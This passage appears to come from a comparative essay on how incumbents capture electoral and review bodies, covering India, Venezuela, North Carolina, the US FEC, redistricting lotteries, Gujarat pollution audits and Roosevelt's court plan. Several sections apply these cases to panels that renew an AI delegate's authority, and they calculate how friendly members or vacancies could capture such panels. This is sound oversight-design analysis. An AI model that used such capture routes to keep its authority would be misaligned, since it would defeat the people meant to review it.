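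Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, told the court it would be wrong to assume that the prime minister and the minister would act against democracy because they have a majority. He also asked why people should trust only one branch of the state (The Indian Express' *Supreme Court split verdict on CEC appointment law reference plea* (2026)). His argument has some historical support. T. N. Seshan, who became chief commissioner in 1990 under the old executive formula, enforced campaign rules against governing and opposition parties alike. Unlike that formula, the Act at least includes an opposition politician in the selection. But Seshan's record is better evidence of his own character than of the merits of the appointment method, and a rule should not depend on a prime minister choosing someone like him.

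The petitioners also have to explain why a temporary arrangement should bind Parliament. In May 2026 the judges suggested that the 2023 ruling had dealt only with the absence of a law (Saxena 2026, *Can The Court Direct Parliament To Make Law To Regulate Appointment*). The petitioners answer that Parliament may replace the panel but not the principle that the executive must not have exclusive control over appointments.

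The question is still unsettled. In March 2024 the Supreme Court refused to suspend appointments under the Act while the case was pending. The government appointed a new chief commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, in February 2025, and the court adjourned the case about 15 times, according to The Telegraph India's *Supreme Court hears challenge to law removing CJI from EC selection panel*. In September 2026 Datta and his colleague Satish Chandra Sharma disagreed about whether two judges could decide it. Five judges are due to hear the challenge on 8 December 2026 (The New Indian Express' *SC forms 5-judge Constitution Bench to hear challenge to EC appointments law* (2026)).

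The choice of those five judges showed a problem with putting a chief justice on an appointment panel. India TV reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant withdrew from the case and said that no judge who might later become chief justice should hear it, because the dispute is partly about that office's powers. A judge who helps choose commissioners may also have to rule on elections that those commissioners run. A retired judge would avoid some of these conflicts, but someone would still have to select that judge for the panel.

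The commissioners may also gain power over how electoral districts are drawn. After Parliament passed bills on redrawing the districts, one petitioner sought an early hearing, arguing that the chief commissioner or a nominated colleague would sit on the new districting commission (Aaj Tak's *CEC और निर्वाचन आयुक्तों की नियुक्ति* (2026)). Whoever controls the appointment panel would then have some influence over the district map.

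### Venezuela: a two-thirds rule with a friendly fallback

On paper, Venezuela protects its National Electoral Council much better than India protects its commission. The 1999 constitution requires five members without ties to political parties. Civil-society groups nominate three, university faculties of law and political science nominate one, and a branch of state that includes the ombudsman and the comptroller general nominates one. The National Assembly elects them to seven-year terms by a two-thirds vote.

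A two-thirds rule can force a government to bargain with its opponents only if the government wouldn't do better from deadlock. When Venezuela's National Assembly failed to agree on an electoral council in 2003, the Supreme Tribunal declared that the legislature had neglected its duty and appointed the council itself. The tribunal filled seats again in 2014, 2016 and 2020. By then the government's allies controlled the tribunal, so deadlock served the government better than a bargain. The opposition won the Assembly in 2015 and still could not change the council.

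After most opposition parties boycotted the 2020 legislative election, the governing party and its allies had a two-thirds majority of their own. In 2021 they appointed a five-member council that included two people with links to the opposition. This was a real concession, but it could be reversed. In June 2023 the council's pro-government members resigned, years before their terms ended, and the Assembly named a new council that August. It again included two members close to the opposition. Its president, Elvis Amoroso, was a former governing-party legislator who had barred opposition politicians from standing for office when he was comptroller general.

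Venezuelans voted for a president on 28 July 2024. Each voting machine printed a tally sheet, and party witnesses were entitled to copies. That night Amoroso announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won about 51% of the vote, with 80% of the tallies counted. A few days later the council raised Maduro's share to nearly 52%, against 43% for his main opponent, Edmundo González. It never published the polling-station results that would have let others check the total. It blamed a cyberattack for the disruption and did not carry out planned post-election audits.

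Opposition volunteers had meanwhile collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines and put them online. The sheets showed González with about 67% of the vote. The Carter Center, a US organisation with observers in the country, concluded that the election was not democratic. The Supreme Tribunal endorsed the council's result anyway.

Juan Carlos Delpino, one of the council members with opposition links, publicly criticised the lack of transparency in the count but could not stop the other members from declaring a winner. The witnesses' copies proved more useful than his vote because the council could withhold only its own records, but the copies could not put González in office.

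Replacing the president did not promptly change the council. In January 2026 US forces captured Maduro, and the tribunal called on his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over as acting president. The Assembly re-elected its president, her brother Jorge, a former head of the electoral council (ABC Color, *El chavista Jorge Rodríguez es reelegido presidente del Parlamento de Venezuela*, 2026). The state newspaper Correo del Orinoco reported that Amoroso was still leading the council that month (*CNE recibe notificación del Parlamento del inició del periodo legislativo 2026-2031*, 2026). In August activists were still demanding the immediate appointment of a new council (Confirmado, *Activistas protestan en la AN para exigir a la mesa de diálogo*, 2026).

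### North Carolina: the same board with a different appointer

North Carolina's State Board of Elections has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The governor used to appoint them, and normally gave his or her own party a majority. From 2016, a Republican legislature facing Democratic governors tried several times to change this. Courts struck down some of the resulting laws, and voters rejected a constitutional amendment in 2018.

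In December 2024 the outgoing legislature took another route, overriding a veto to move the board appointments from the governor to the state auditor. Republicans had just won the auditor's office, while a Democrat, Josh Stein, had won the governorship. A trial court ruled against the law in April 2025, but the state's Court of Appeals let it take effect during the litigation. In May the new auditor, Dave Boliek, named a board with a 3–2 Republican majority, replacing one with a 3–2 Democratic majority.

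At the appeal hearing, Stein's lawyer argued that voters elect people to particular offices, so the legislature cannot treat those offices as interchangeable. He warned that if voters later chose a Democratic auditor, legislators could move the appointment power again. The legislature's lawyer replied that the state constitution lets legislators assign duties among the elected heads of the executive branch, and that no clause expressly forbids this assignment (Carolina Journal's *Appeals Court takes on NC elections board appointments dispute*).

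In September 2026 the Court of Appeals ruled two to one for the legislature. The trial judges had found the law "unconstitutional beyond a reasonable doubt" (Saksa, 2026, *North Carolina appellate court OKs Republican lawmakers' scheme to maintain GOP control*). The appeals majority acknowledged that the law had produced a partisan shift but found no breach of the separation of powers (Burris, *GOP 'power grab' as North Carolina court hands elections to far-right auditor*). Stein has asked the state's Supreme Court to review the decision (Fowler, 2026, *NC Gov. Hauls Election Board Appointment Fight To Top Court*).

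Legislators can fairly say that the new formula is no more partisan than the old one. The governor and the auditor both run in elections the board administers, so either would be choosing their own reviewers. The old board also divided by party. Carolina Journal's *Judge reissues original order in NC election board case* reports that its Democratic majority voted 3–2 in January 2025 against holding hearings on complaints about county election officials. Stein's stronger complaint is about the legislature's power to move appointments from one office to another. A legislature that can always give them to whichever officeholder is friendly will usually get the board it wants, whoever voters elect to each office.

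The new majority's effect on voting is harder to establish. In September 2026 the board voted along party lines to make counties reject mail-in ballots whose inner envelope was unsealed, even if the rest of the package was sealed. Stacy Eggers, a Republican member, said the voter's experience would not change (WFAE's *Lawsuit seeks to block new NC mail-in ballot processes* (2026)). A federal judge declined to block the guidance and found that the requirements were not burdensome.

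Common Cause, an advocacy group, estimated that officials had rejected about 3% of mail-in ballots, double the share in 2022. But its figures came from monitors in 27 counties, and nobody could say how many rejections were due to the new guidance, according to WFAE's *Gov. Stein encourages in-person voting, citing 'rejection rate' for mail-in ballots* (2026). The change in who controls the board is therefore much better documented than any harm to voters.

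### What the cross-national studies found

In 2008, Jonathan Hartlyn, Jennifer McCoy and Thomas Mustillo published one of the first systematic studies of whether independent commissions run better elections. They assessed whether presidential elections across Latin America met an acceptable standard. Elections tended to be better where the commission was professional and independent, even after they accounted for other political and socioeconomic conditions. Formal legal independence helped where people were already likely to respect the rules.

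Sarah Birch's study of the same year looked at public confidence instead, using surveys from 28 elections in new and established democracies. Confidence was higher in countries with proportional representation and public funding for parties, but formally independent commissions brought no similar benefit.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Hartlyn and his colleagues studied a single region with many young democracies, while Birch's sample included rich countries where a ministry runs trusted elections. The studies also measured different outcomes, and voters' trust in an election does not always match its quality. Nicholas Kerr and Anna Lührmann illustrated this in 2017 by combining opinion surveys with expert ratings of elections. Trust was higher where commissions had more autonomy in practice, but lower where the media were freer, probably because free media report manipulation.

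Carolien van Ham and Staffan Lindberg investigated the conflicting results in 2015, using worldwide expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project, a large database on political institutions. They found that the effect of a commission's formal design depends on the type of regime and the quality of its government. In 2019 van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett used surveys of electoral authorities in roughly 70 countries to distinguish commissions' legal independence from their independence in practice. The two were only loosely related, and independence in practice was more closely related to the quality of elections.

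Formal independence scores are a poor guide to how an election will go if enough countries resemble Venezuela or Denmark. A researcher coding Venezuela's constitution would record members without party ties, outside nominations, a two-thirds vote and long terms, and would probably rate the electoral council as highly independent. The coding would leave out the tribunal that filled the seats and the members who resigned early. Denmark, by contrast, would score low on formal independence but high on the quality of its elections.

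Independence in practice predicts election quality better than formal independence does, partly because of how researchers measure it. Experts usually rate a commission after seeing how it behaved. An expert who watched the 2024 Venezuelan count would give low scores to both the electoral council's independence and the quality of the election, so the correlation is partly a result of the rating method. The finding is also of limited use to someone designing a commission, who can write appointment rules but can't guarantee that the commissioners will behave well.

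Causation is hard to establish for other reasons too. Countries often create independent commissions because they have had fraudulent elections, which can make the commissions look ineffective or even harmful. Governments willing to lose may create strong commissions, but they would have held fair elections anyway. Courts, newspapers and honest officials can protect both the commission and the vote. Following one country before and after a reform removes some of these problems, but reforms often come with a new government or constitution. North Carolina offers an unusually clean comparison because the appointer changed while the board's size and party cap stayed the same, but even there the effect on voters is uncertain.

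### When a commission cannot act

A commission with no friendly members can still protect an incumbent if enough of its seats are empty. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats. It needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a penalty or issue formal advice, so three empty seats block these actions as effectively as three friendly members would.

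The FEC reached that point in a few months. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January 2025 to work for Vice President JD Vance. Weeks later President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic chair, who disputed that her dismissal was legal. A second Republican resigned by the end of April, which left three members, and a third Republican resigned in October. The two remaining commissioners are Democrats (CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026)).

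In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties. It has since resolved none. Its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year, CBS News reports. Staff still publish campaign finance reports and accept complaints, but they cannot send any case to a vote.

Delay at an electoral commission can permanently protect people accused of violations, because the deadline for seeking penalties can pass. The five-year period for seeking civil penalties in court is running out in 95 cases at the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*. One pending complaint accuses Trump of unlawfully controlling the political fund MAGA Inc., whose spokesperson denies any wrongdoing. The president nominates FEC members, so Trump could be a party to a case while deciding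 when to nominate the people who would judge it.

It is hard to call this a plan, though. Trump dismissed one commissioner, and the other three resigned. He nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but the Senate did not give them a hearing until November. The paralysis also blocks complaints against Democrats, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, asked the White House to restore the quorum so she could get advice on her own spending. Still, inaction protects an incumbent in much the same way whether or not anyone intended it.

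On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee approved the two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote. The full Senate, where Republicans hold 53 seats, seems likely to confirm them before Democrats take control in early 2027, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. Former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood (2026), in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). Either party can therefore use a vacancy to its advantage. Confirmation would give the commission exactly four members, two from each party. All four would have to agree to penalise anyone, and a single resignation would again leave the commission unable to act.

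A second US body lost all its members in 2026. The Election Assistance Commission helps states run elections and certifies voting systems. It has four seats and needs three votes to act. Each party can hold at most two seats, but this limit does not require anyone to fill them. Both Republican members left that year. On 9 July, ten days after the Supreme Court widened presidential power over independent agencies, Trump dismissed the two Democrats. *Trump fires members of key election commission ahead of midterms* reports that the White House said he reserved the right to remove people not "totally aligned" with the task of securing elections.

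Lowering the quorum as members leave would keep such bodies working, but it would also let an incumbent drive out opponents and rule through the friendly members who remain. Letting members stay after their terms expire is safer, and the FEC already allows it. Weintraub had stayed on for years under that rule. But this doesn't help when members resign or a president removes them. An appointer outside the incumbent's control could fill any seat still vacant after a fixed deadline, although choosing that appointer would then matter as much as the original formula.

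### Multi-party and supermajority appointment

Giving several parties seats on a commission does not require the commissioners to be impartial. In a 2008 study of votes on the council of Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute, Federico Estévez, Eric Magar and Guillermo Rosas found that its officially non-partisan members tended to vote in line with the parties that had sponsored them. The institute still ran elections that much of the country accepted, including the 2000 election that ended seven decades of single-party rule. The researchers attributed this to rival parties' nominees watching and checking each other. One successful institution is thin evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible.

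Giving the opposition seats on a commission only works if its votes can affect decisions. Opposition figures held two of five seats on Venezuela's council, and Democrats hold two of five on North Carolina's board. In both places the majority could decide without them. Minority members can still learn what the majority is doing and tell the public, as Delpino did, which is useful to voters and courts that are free to respond. But giving the minority a veto over every decision creates the FEC's problem, where half the members can protect anybody by blocking action.

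A better compromise is probably to require broad agreement on who joins the commission and a simple majority for its decisions. Parties then have a reason to look for people their rivals can tolerate, and the commission can still act when its members disagree. No cross-national study has properly tested this combination, since most compare broad types of commission rather than voting rules.

A supermajority rule also works only if no single party holds the supermajority, since that party could appoint whomever it likes, and if the incumbent does not prefer deadlock. Venezuela met neither condition. If an AI delegate kept its authority whenever its review panel had empty seats, the company that runs it would gain by rejecting every candidate. If the delegate's authority lapsed instead, its opponents could reject every candidate to end that authority. The fallback therefore has to be something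 neither side can predict or control, such as drawing lots, which Mexico does when its legislators cannot agree on electoral councillors.

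## Choosing reviewers by lot or by outside assignment

Mexico draws lots for electoral councillors only when its legislators cannot agree. Some bodies draw their members at random from a pool of eligible people as a first step. In a related method, outside assignment, someone with no stake in the result assigns a reviewer to each party under review. Both methods stop an incumbent from picking its own reviewers, but someone still has to decide who is in the pool, and an incumbent can try to influence that decision.

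### California: screening, strikes and a draw

California's voters created the Citizens Redistricting Commission in 2008 to draw the state's legislative districts, and added US House districts two years later. It has 14 members: five from each of the two largest parties and four from neither. The California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021) sets out five steps:

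1. Any registered voter may apply. The State Auditor, who audits state agencies, removes people with conflicts of interest. For example, nobody may serve who has run for state or federal office, worked for a party or registered as a lobbyist in the past ten years, or whose close relatives have.
2. Three auditors screen the remaining applicants and choose the 60 best qualified, 20 from each major party and 20 from neither. The State Auditor draws these three screeners by lot, also one from each group.
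3. The majority and minority leaders of both legislative chambers may each strike up to two names from each group of 20, or 24 names in total.
4. The State Auditor draws eight commissioners at random from the names left: three from each major party and two from neither.
5. Those eight choose six more from the same pool, two from each group. Five of the eight must agree, including at least two from each major party and one from neither.

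Applicants must also have voted in two of the previous three elections. State of Elections (2011), a William & Mary Law School blog, summed up the message to applicants as "be engaged, but not too engaged."

The screeners have the most discretion, since they cut thousands of applications to 120 interviews and then to 60 names, according to the California State Auditor's *State Auditor's Responsibilities in the Selection Process*. They are drawn by lot, so an incumbent cannot choose them. Each party's legislators can strike the four people they fear most from every group of 20, but they cannot add anyone.

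The USC Schwarzenegger Institute's *Redistricting Commission Diversity Report* found that the auditors' screening made the pool more diverse, but the leaders' strikes noticeably reduced the number of Latino applicants before the draw. In July 2020 the draw produced no Latino commissioners among the first eight, in a state where about 40% of residents are Latino. The eight then chose the other six, which Capitol Weekly described as a high-pressure decision, and added several Latino members. Letting the first eight choose the rest allows a commission to correct an unlucky draw, but it also means that a draw favouring one side could affect the remaining seats. The cross-party voting rule limits that risk.

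### Michigan: a larger pool and less screening

In 2018, Michigan's voters approved a 13-member commission whose design leaves much less to anyone's judgment. The Michigan Constitution's *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts* requires the secretary of state to mail applications to 10,000 randomly selected voters, and to keep mailing until enough qualified people from each political group have replied. Anyone else may apply too. Nobody ranks the applicants on merit, and the secretary of state removes only those whose applications are incomplete or show that they are ineligible.

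A first random draw then reduces the applicants to 200, with 60 from each major party and 80 who belong to neither. Half of each group should come from people who answered the mailings. The draw also uses statistical weights so that the 200 resemble the state's population in geography and demographics. *Commission Selection Process*, by Voters Not Politicians, the group that campaigned for the commission, explains that the weights keep one city, region or age group from dominating it. Legislative leaders may strike 20 of the 200 names, or 10%, compared with 40% in California. A second draw picks four commissioners from each major party and five from neither.

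If a commissioner leaves, the secretary of state draws a replacement from the same group in the original pool. This guards against the kind of paralysis that vacancies caused at the US Federal Election Commission. Michigan used this rule in early 2024, when three commissioners left.

On 21 December 2023 three federal judges unanimously held that the commission had violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, as Ballotpedia (2025) records. They found that race was the main factor in drawing 13 Detroit-area districts, seven in the state House and six in the Senate. The same commission redrew both maps, and the judges approved the new Senate map in July 2024. Four weeks after the December ruling, two Republican legislators introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Joint Resolution L* (2024), which proposed abolishing the commission.

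The ruling is good evidence that a randomly chosen commission can make a serious legal mistake, but it does little to show capture, because the judges did not find that a party had controlled the commissioners. Legislatures also lose racial gerrymandering cases, and Michigan's legislators had no power to replace the commission that lost this one.

### Ohio: politicians on the commission

The seven members of Ohio's commission are the governor, the state auditor, the secretary of state, and four people appointed by the party leaders in the legislature. Republicans held all three statewide offices in 2022, which gave them five of the seven seats. That March the commission approved a congressional map in a 5–2 party-line vote, according to Ballotpedia.

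To encourage bargaining, Ohio's constitution limits a map without minority-party support to four years instead of ten. That is a weak penalty for a majority that expects to control the next redraw too. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled seven times against maps from the commission or the legislature, but the state still held elections on maps the court had rejected.

In October 2025 both Democrats on the commission voted for the new congressional map, although it targeted two of their party's seats. If they had refused, the legislature could have passed a harsher map on its own, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that the commission was impartial.

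Defenders of Ohio's arrangement can argue that voters know who drew the map and can vote those officials out, which they can't do with commissioners chosen by lot. In 2024, Ohioans rejected a proposal for a citizens' commission after opponents made this argument. The argument is fair for most public decisions but weaker for district maps, because the officials who would answer to the voters also decide how to group those voters into districts.

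The evidence is mixed on how much better commissions' maps are overall. Jamie Carson, Michael Crespin and Ryan Williamson compared US House elections from 1972 to 2012 and found closer contests under maps from commissions and courts than under maps from legislatures. Seth Masket, Jonathan Winburn and Gerald Wright looked at state legislatures in 2012 and concluded that the choice of mapmaker made little difference to competition or polarisation. Both studies grouped together very different commissions, few of which used a lottery. States that adopt commissions may also differ politically from other states. Kenny and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using simulations, and still found a partisan effect in Michigan. The case for a lottery therefore rests mainly on what it prevents incumbents from doing.

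### How often a lottery produces a captured panel

Suppose that nine people, drawn at random from a large pool, decide by simple majority whether to renew an AI delegate's authority. A share *p* of the pool favours the delegate for reasons other than the merits. The chance of drawing exactly *k* such people is

C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*)

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. The panel is captured if *k* is five or more. With 20% of the pool in the delegate's favour, the chance of exactly five is 1.65%, the chance of six is 0.28%, and larger numbers add about 0.03%, for a total of about 2%.

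| Share of the pool favouring the delegate | Chance of five or more on the panel | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 26.7% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 23.2% |

Doubling the share of the pool that is friendly to the delegate, from 20% to 40%, makes capture of the panel about 14 times as likely. A lottery therefore protects a review only while the delegate's friends are a minority of the pool. Once they are a majority, they will usually be a majority of the panel too, even if the draw is honest.

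The larger the panel, the more likely its majority is to match the pool's. If 40% of the pool is friendly, a 101-member panel has about a 2% chance of a friendly majority, and if 60% is, the chance is about 98%. Adding members therefore helps only when the designer has good reason to trust the pool.

Requiring seven votes for renewal reduces the risk at 40% from about 27% to 2.5%, as the last column shows. But this works only if the delegate's authority lapses without those seven votes. If the authority continues unless seven members vote to end it, three friendly members can save the delegate, and the chance of drawing at least three is 77%. The seven-vote rule also helps the delegate's enemies. If 20% of the pool would vote against renewal whatever the delegate had done, the chance of drawing at least three of them, enough to block renewal, is 26%.

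The same arithmetic shows why California gives both parties equal strikes. Legislative leaders there can remove 40% of the names before the draw. If one party had all the strikes and used them only on people who weren't its friends, its friends would go from a fifth of the pool to a third. In a large pool, that would raise the chance of a captured nine-member panel from 2% to about 14%, even with a fair draw.

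California and Michigan further reduce the role of luck by setting quotas for party members. But quotas require a way to tell which group each person belongs to. An American voter's party registration or sworn affiliation roughly indicates which politicians they favour, but no comparable record shows who favours an AI system.

### Gujarat: assigning auditors to factories

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The pool of reviewers there was plainly unreliable, and the researchers tested whether a different arrangement could make those same reviewers more honest.

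Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting factories had needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. Under the rules, an auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

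The sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
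- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

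Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant. Independent checks found 59% over the limit. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where only 19% of the independent readings fell. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the independent checks. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new system.

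About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to lose from accurate audits because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the average effect is somewhat uncertain, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

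### What the experiment can credit

The experiment gives strong evidence for the package of changes, but it does not show how much random assignment contributed, because every plant in the new system got the random auditor, the central fee and the checks together. It also had no group in which the regulator picked auditors deliberately, so it does not show whether a lottery works better than a careful official.

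The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and checks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests the bonus mattered, but the comparison is over time, so something else could have changed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent check, which suggests that checks have an effect of their own. Because the same firms behaved differently in the two groups, hiring better auditors cannot explain all of the improvement.

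Duflo and colleagues argue that the scheme's parts depend on each other. Without checks, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. If the fee did not cover the cost of an audit, even an independent auditor would have a reason to skip the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, and it would be unwise to copy only the lottery. The researchers also warn that results might weaken over time, for example if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

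Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants so that neither auditors nor regulators can choose. National rules followed ten years later but are less clear. The Environment Audit Rules, 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require a "random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects, but another clause lists audits undertaken "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under review. The rules also leave the size and payment of audit fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies can use the second clause to choose their own auditors, much of the old problem could return.

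### Reliance on advisers

Lay members often depend on staff and experts, so an incumbent might influence a randomly chosen panel by choosing who briefs it. Michigan's court defeat supports this worry. According to the judges, the commissioners had largely followed hired advisers, who told them to reduce the Black share of the electorate in Detroit-area districts to well under half.

Outsiders can also mislead a panel. In 2011 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Democratic members of Congress had secretly organised supposedly local groups to testify before California's first redistricting commission. How much the testimony affected the map is disputed, but the commission's rules for selecting members could not have prevented it.

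Elected legislators and appointed experts also depend on advisers, so that dependence is a reason to protect the staff rather than abandon the lottery. Michigan's commission hires its own advisers and can keep or dismiss them only with the vote of at least one commissioner from each political group. A panel can also hire two advisers with opposing views, which costs more but makes one-sided advice easier to notice. A panel reviewing an AI delegate would be in a poor position to judge it if the panel's only technical experts worked for the system's developer, however the panel was chosen.

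### Volunteers and the public

People who apply to sit on a commission probably have more free time and stronger political opinions than people who don't. Michigan's mailings reach people who would never have looked for an application, but the recipients still decide whether to reply. Statistical weights can correct for age or region using the state's population data, but nobody has measured enthusiasm, so weights cannot correct for it.

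Relying on volunteers could be a bigger problem for an AI delegate than for district maps, since the people who volunteer to review an AI system may mostly be its admirers and opponents. Good pay and protected time off would bring in more people with moderate views. Michigan pays its redistricting commissioners at least a quarter of the governor's salary and forbids employers to punish them for serving. Compulsory service, as with juries, would be a stronger remedy, but it would be hard to justify for work that lasts months. Even so, volunteers chosen at random are likely to be more independent than those the incumbent chooses.

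### Control of the pool and the draw

Whoever writes the eligibility rules can bias the pool with a requirement that sounds neutral. For instance, a rule that reviewers must have professional experience with a particular AI system might admit mainly its developer's former employees and customers. To guard against this, the founding rules should set the criteria before anyone knows who will apply, and leave officials as little discretion as possible in applying them. Michigan's rules come closer to this than California's, but they lack California's check on whether applicants can do the work.

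The draw needs protection too. *Redistricting Commission politics* (Lucas, 2010) reports that California's State Auditor used a spinning wire basket and numbered balls in 2010. The 2020 draw was broadcast live. An audience makes cheating harder but not impossible. In 1980 a group that included the announcer of Pennsylvania's televised lottery weighted most of the balls so that only fours and sixes were likely to come up, and the winning number was 666. Tampering is even harder to see when software makes the draw. Eddie Tipton, the security director of an association that ran lotteries for many US states, planted code that made some winning numbers predictable, and he pleaded guilty in 2017.

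A better method lets anybody repeat the draw. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, uses one to choose ten voting members of the committee that selects its leaders. Donald Eastlake described it in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (2004):

1. The organiser publishes a numbered list of everyone in the pool and gives people time to object to errors.
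2. The organiser names a future source of random numbers that nobody involved controls, such as a particular government lottery on a particular date, and publishes the formula that will turn its result into a list of winners.
3. After the lottery, anyone can put its numbers into the formula and check that they get the same names.

The organiser must fix the list of names and choose the lottery before the result is known. Otherwise, the organiser could rearrange the names until a friend won, or look through several lotteries for one that a friend had won.

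This prevents anyone from rigging the draw, but it doesn't help if someone has already filled the pool with allies. Volunteers for the Task Force's committee have traditionally qualified by attending Task Force meetings, so a large company could gain seats by sending more employees. The rules therefore allow at most two of the ten members to come from the same employer.

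## How many seats and for how long: packing the courts

A fair draw or a balanced appointment panel decides who fills a given set of seats. An incumbent who cannot influence that choice may still be able to add seats or cut short the terms of the people in them. Changing a court's size or membership to change its decisions is called court-packing.

### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

In 1935 and 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down several laws of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic relief and regulation. On 5 February 1937, three months after his re-election, Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint one new judge for each federal judge who was over 70, had served at least ten years and did not retire within six months. The bill capped the Supreme Court at 15 members. Six of the nine justices were over 70, so he could have added six.

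Roosevelt's *Message to Congress on the Reorganization of the Judicial Branch* (1937) gave overwork as the reason for adding judges. The Supreme Court had declined to hear 717 of 867 petitions in the previous year, and he argued that many judges stayed on long after their strength had failed.

That reason matched the bill's terms poorly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937) pointed out that the number of new judges depended on the age of the sitting ones, not on the number of waiting cases. Only 24 federal judges were then 70 or older, and only ten of those sat in the district courts, where trials take place. If an old judge retired, the court would lose the extra seat and gain no capacity. The Attorney General told the committee that if the justices thought six additions would harm the Court, they could resign.

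Senior judges also disputed the backlog. At a conference later that year, they counted 17 courts behind on their cases, down from 34 the year before, and asked for only 16 new judges, according to Time (1937). They added that Roosevelt's delay in filling vacancies had slowed one appeals court.

In a radio address in March, Roosevelt made a different argument. He said that the Court's majority had been judging whether laws were wise instead of whether they were lawful, and that the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". This argument was more serious than his first, because a handful of people with life tenure had blocked policies that voters had just endorsed by a landslide. Supporters said the bill would "unpack" the Court, and pointed out that Congress had changed the number of justices seven times before.

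The committee replied that since John Adams left office in 1801, Congress had changed the number of seats for purely administrative reasons except in 1866, when it cut the Court from ten seats to seven, probably to stop President Andrew Johnson from filling vacancies. The committee worried most that a later majority could use the method that produced a court friendly to minimum wages to produce a hostile one. The Court would also have no fixed size, because the number of seats would depend on which old justices chose to leave. One justice retired in June, which lowered the maximum from 15 to 14, and a court of 14 can split evenly. If judges were too old, the committee said, the country could amend the Constitution to set fixed terms or a retirement age.

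The House Judiciary Committee never released the bill, and in July the Senate rejected Roosevelt's plan by 70 votes to 20, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center records. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, so his own party had defeated him.

Roosevelt was protecting his programme. His hold on office was not at stake, because the Constitution did not yet limit how many terms a president could serve and he had just won 46 of the 48 states.

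### Whether the threat changed the Court's votes

The Court began to uphold New Deal laws while Congress was still debating the plan. The change is usually credited to Justice Owen Roberts, whose vote a humorist called "the switch in time that saved nine". The order of events matters here:

- 1 June 1936: the Court strikes down New York's minimum wage for women by five to four, with Roberts in the majority.
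- 3 November: Roosevelt wins re-election.
- 19 December: the justices vote in private on a similar law from Washington State, and Roberts votes to uphold it.
- 5 February 1937: Roosevelt announces his plan.
- A few days later: lawyers argue the cases on the National Labor Relations Act, a New Deal law on trade unions.
- 29 March: the Court announces that it has upheld the Washington law by five to four.
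- 12 April: the Court upholds the Labor Relations Act, also by five to four.

Roberts therefore voted for the Washington law seven weeks before the plan became public. In *42. The Switch in Time That Saved Nine*, Vladeck accepts that the plan cannot have caused that vote, but suspects that the election influenced it, because Roosevelt had campaigned against the Court. After he retired, Roberts himself wrote that it was difficult to see how the Court could have resisted "the popular urge" for uniform national standards. Felix Frankfurter, who later sat with him, thought it ludicrous that Roberts had given way to politics.

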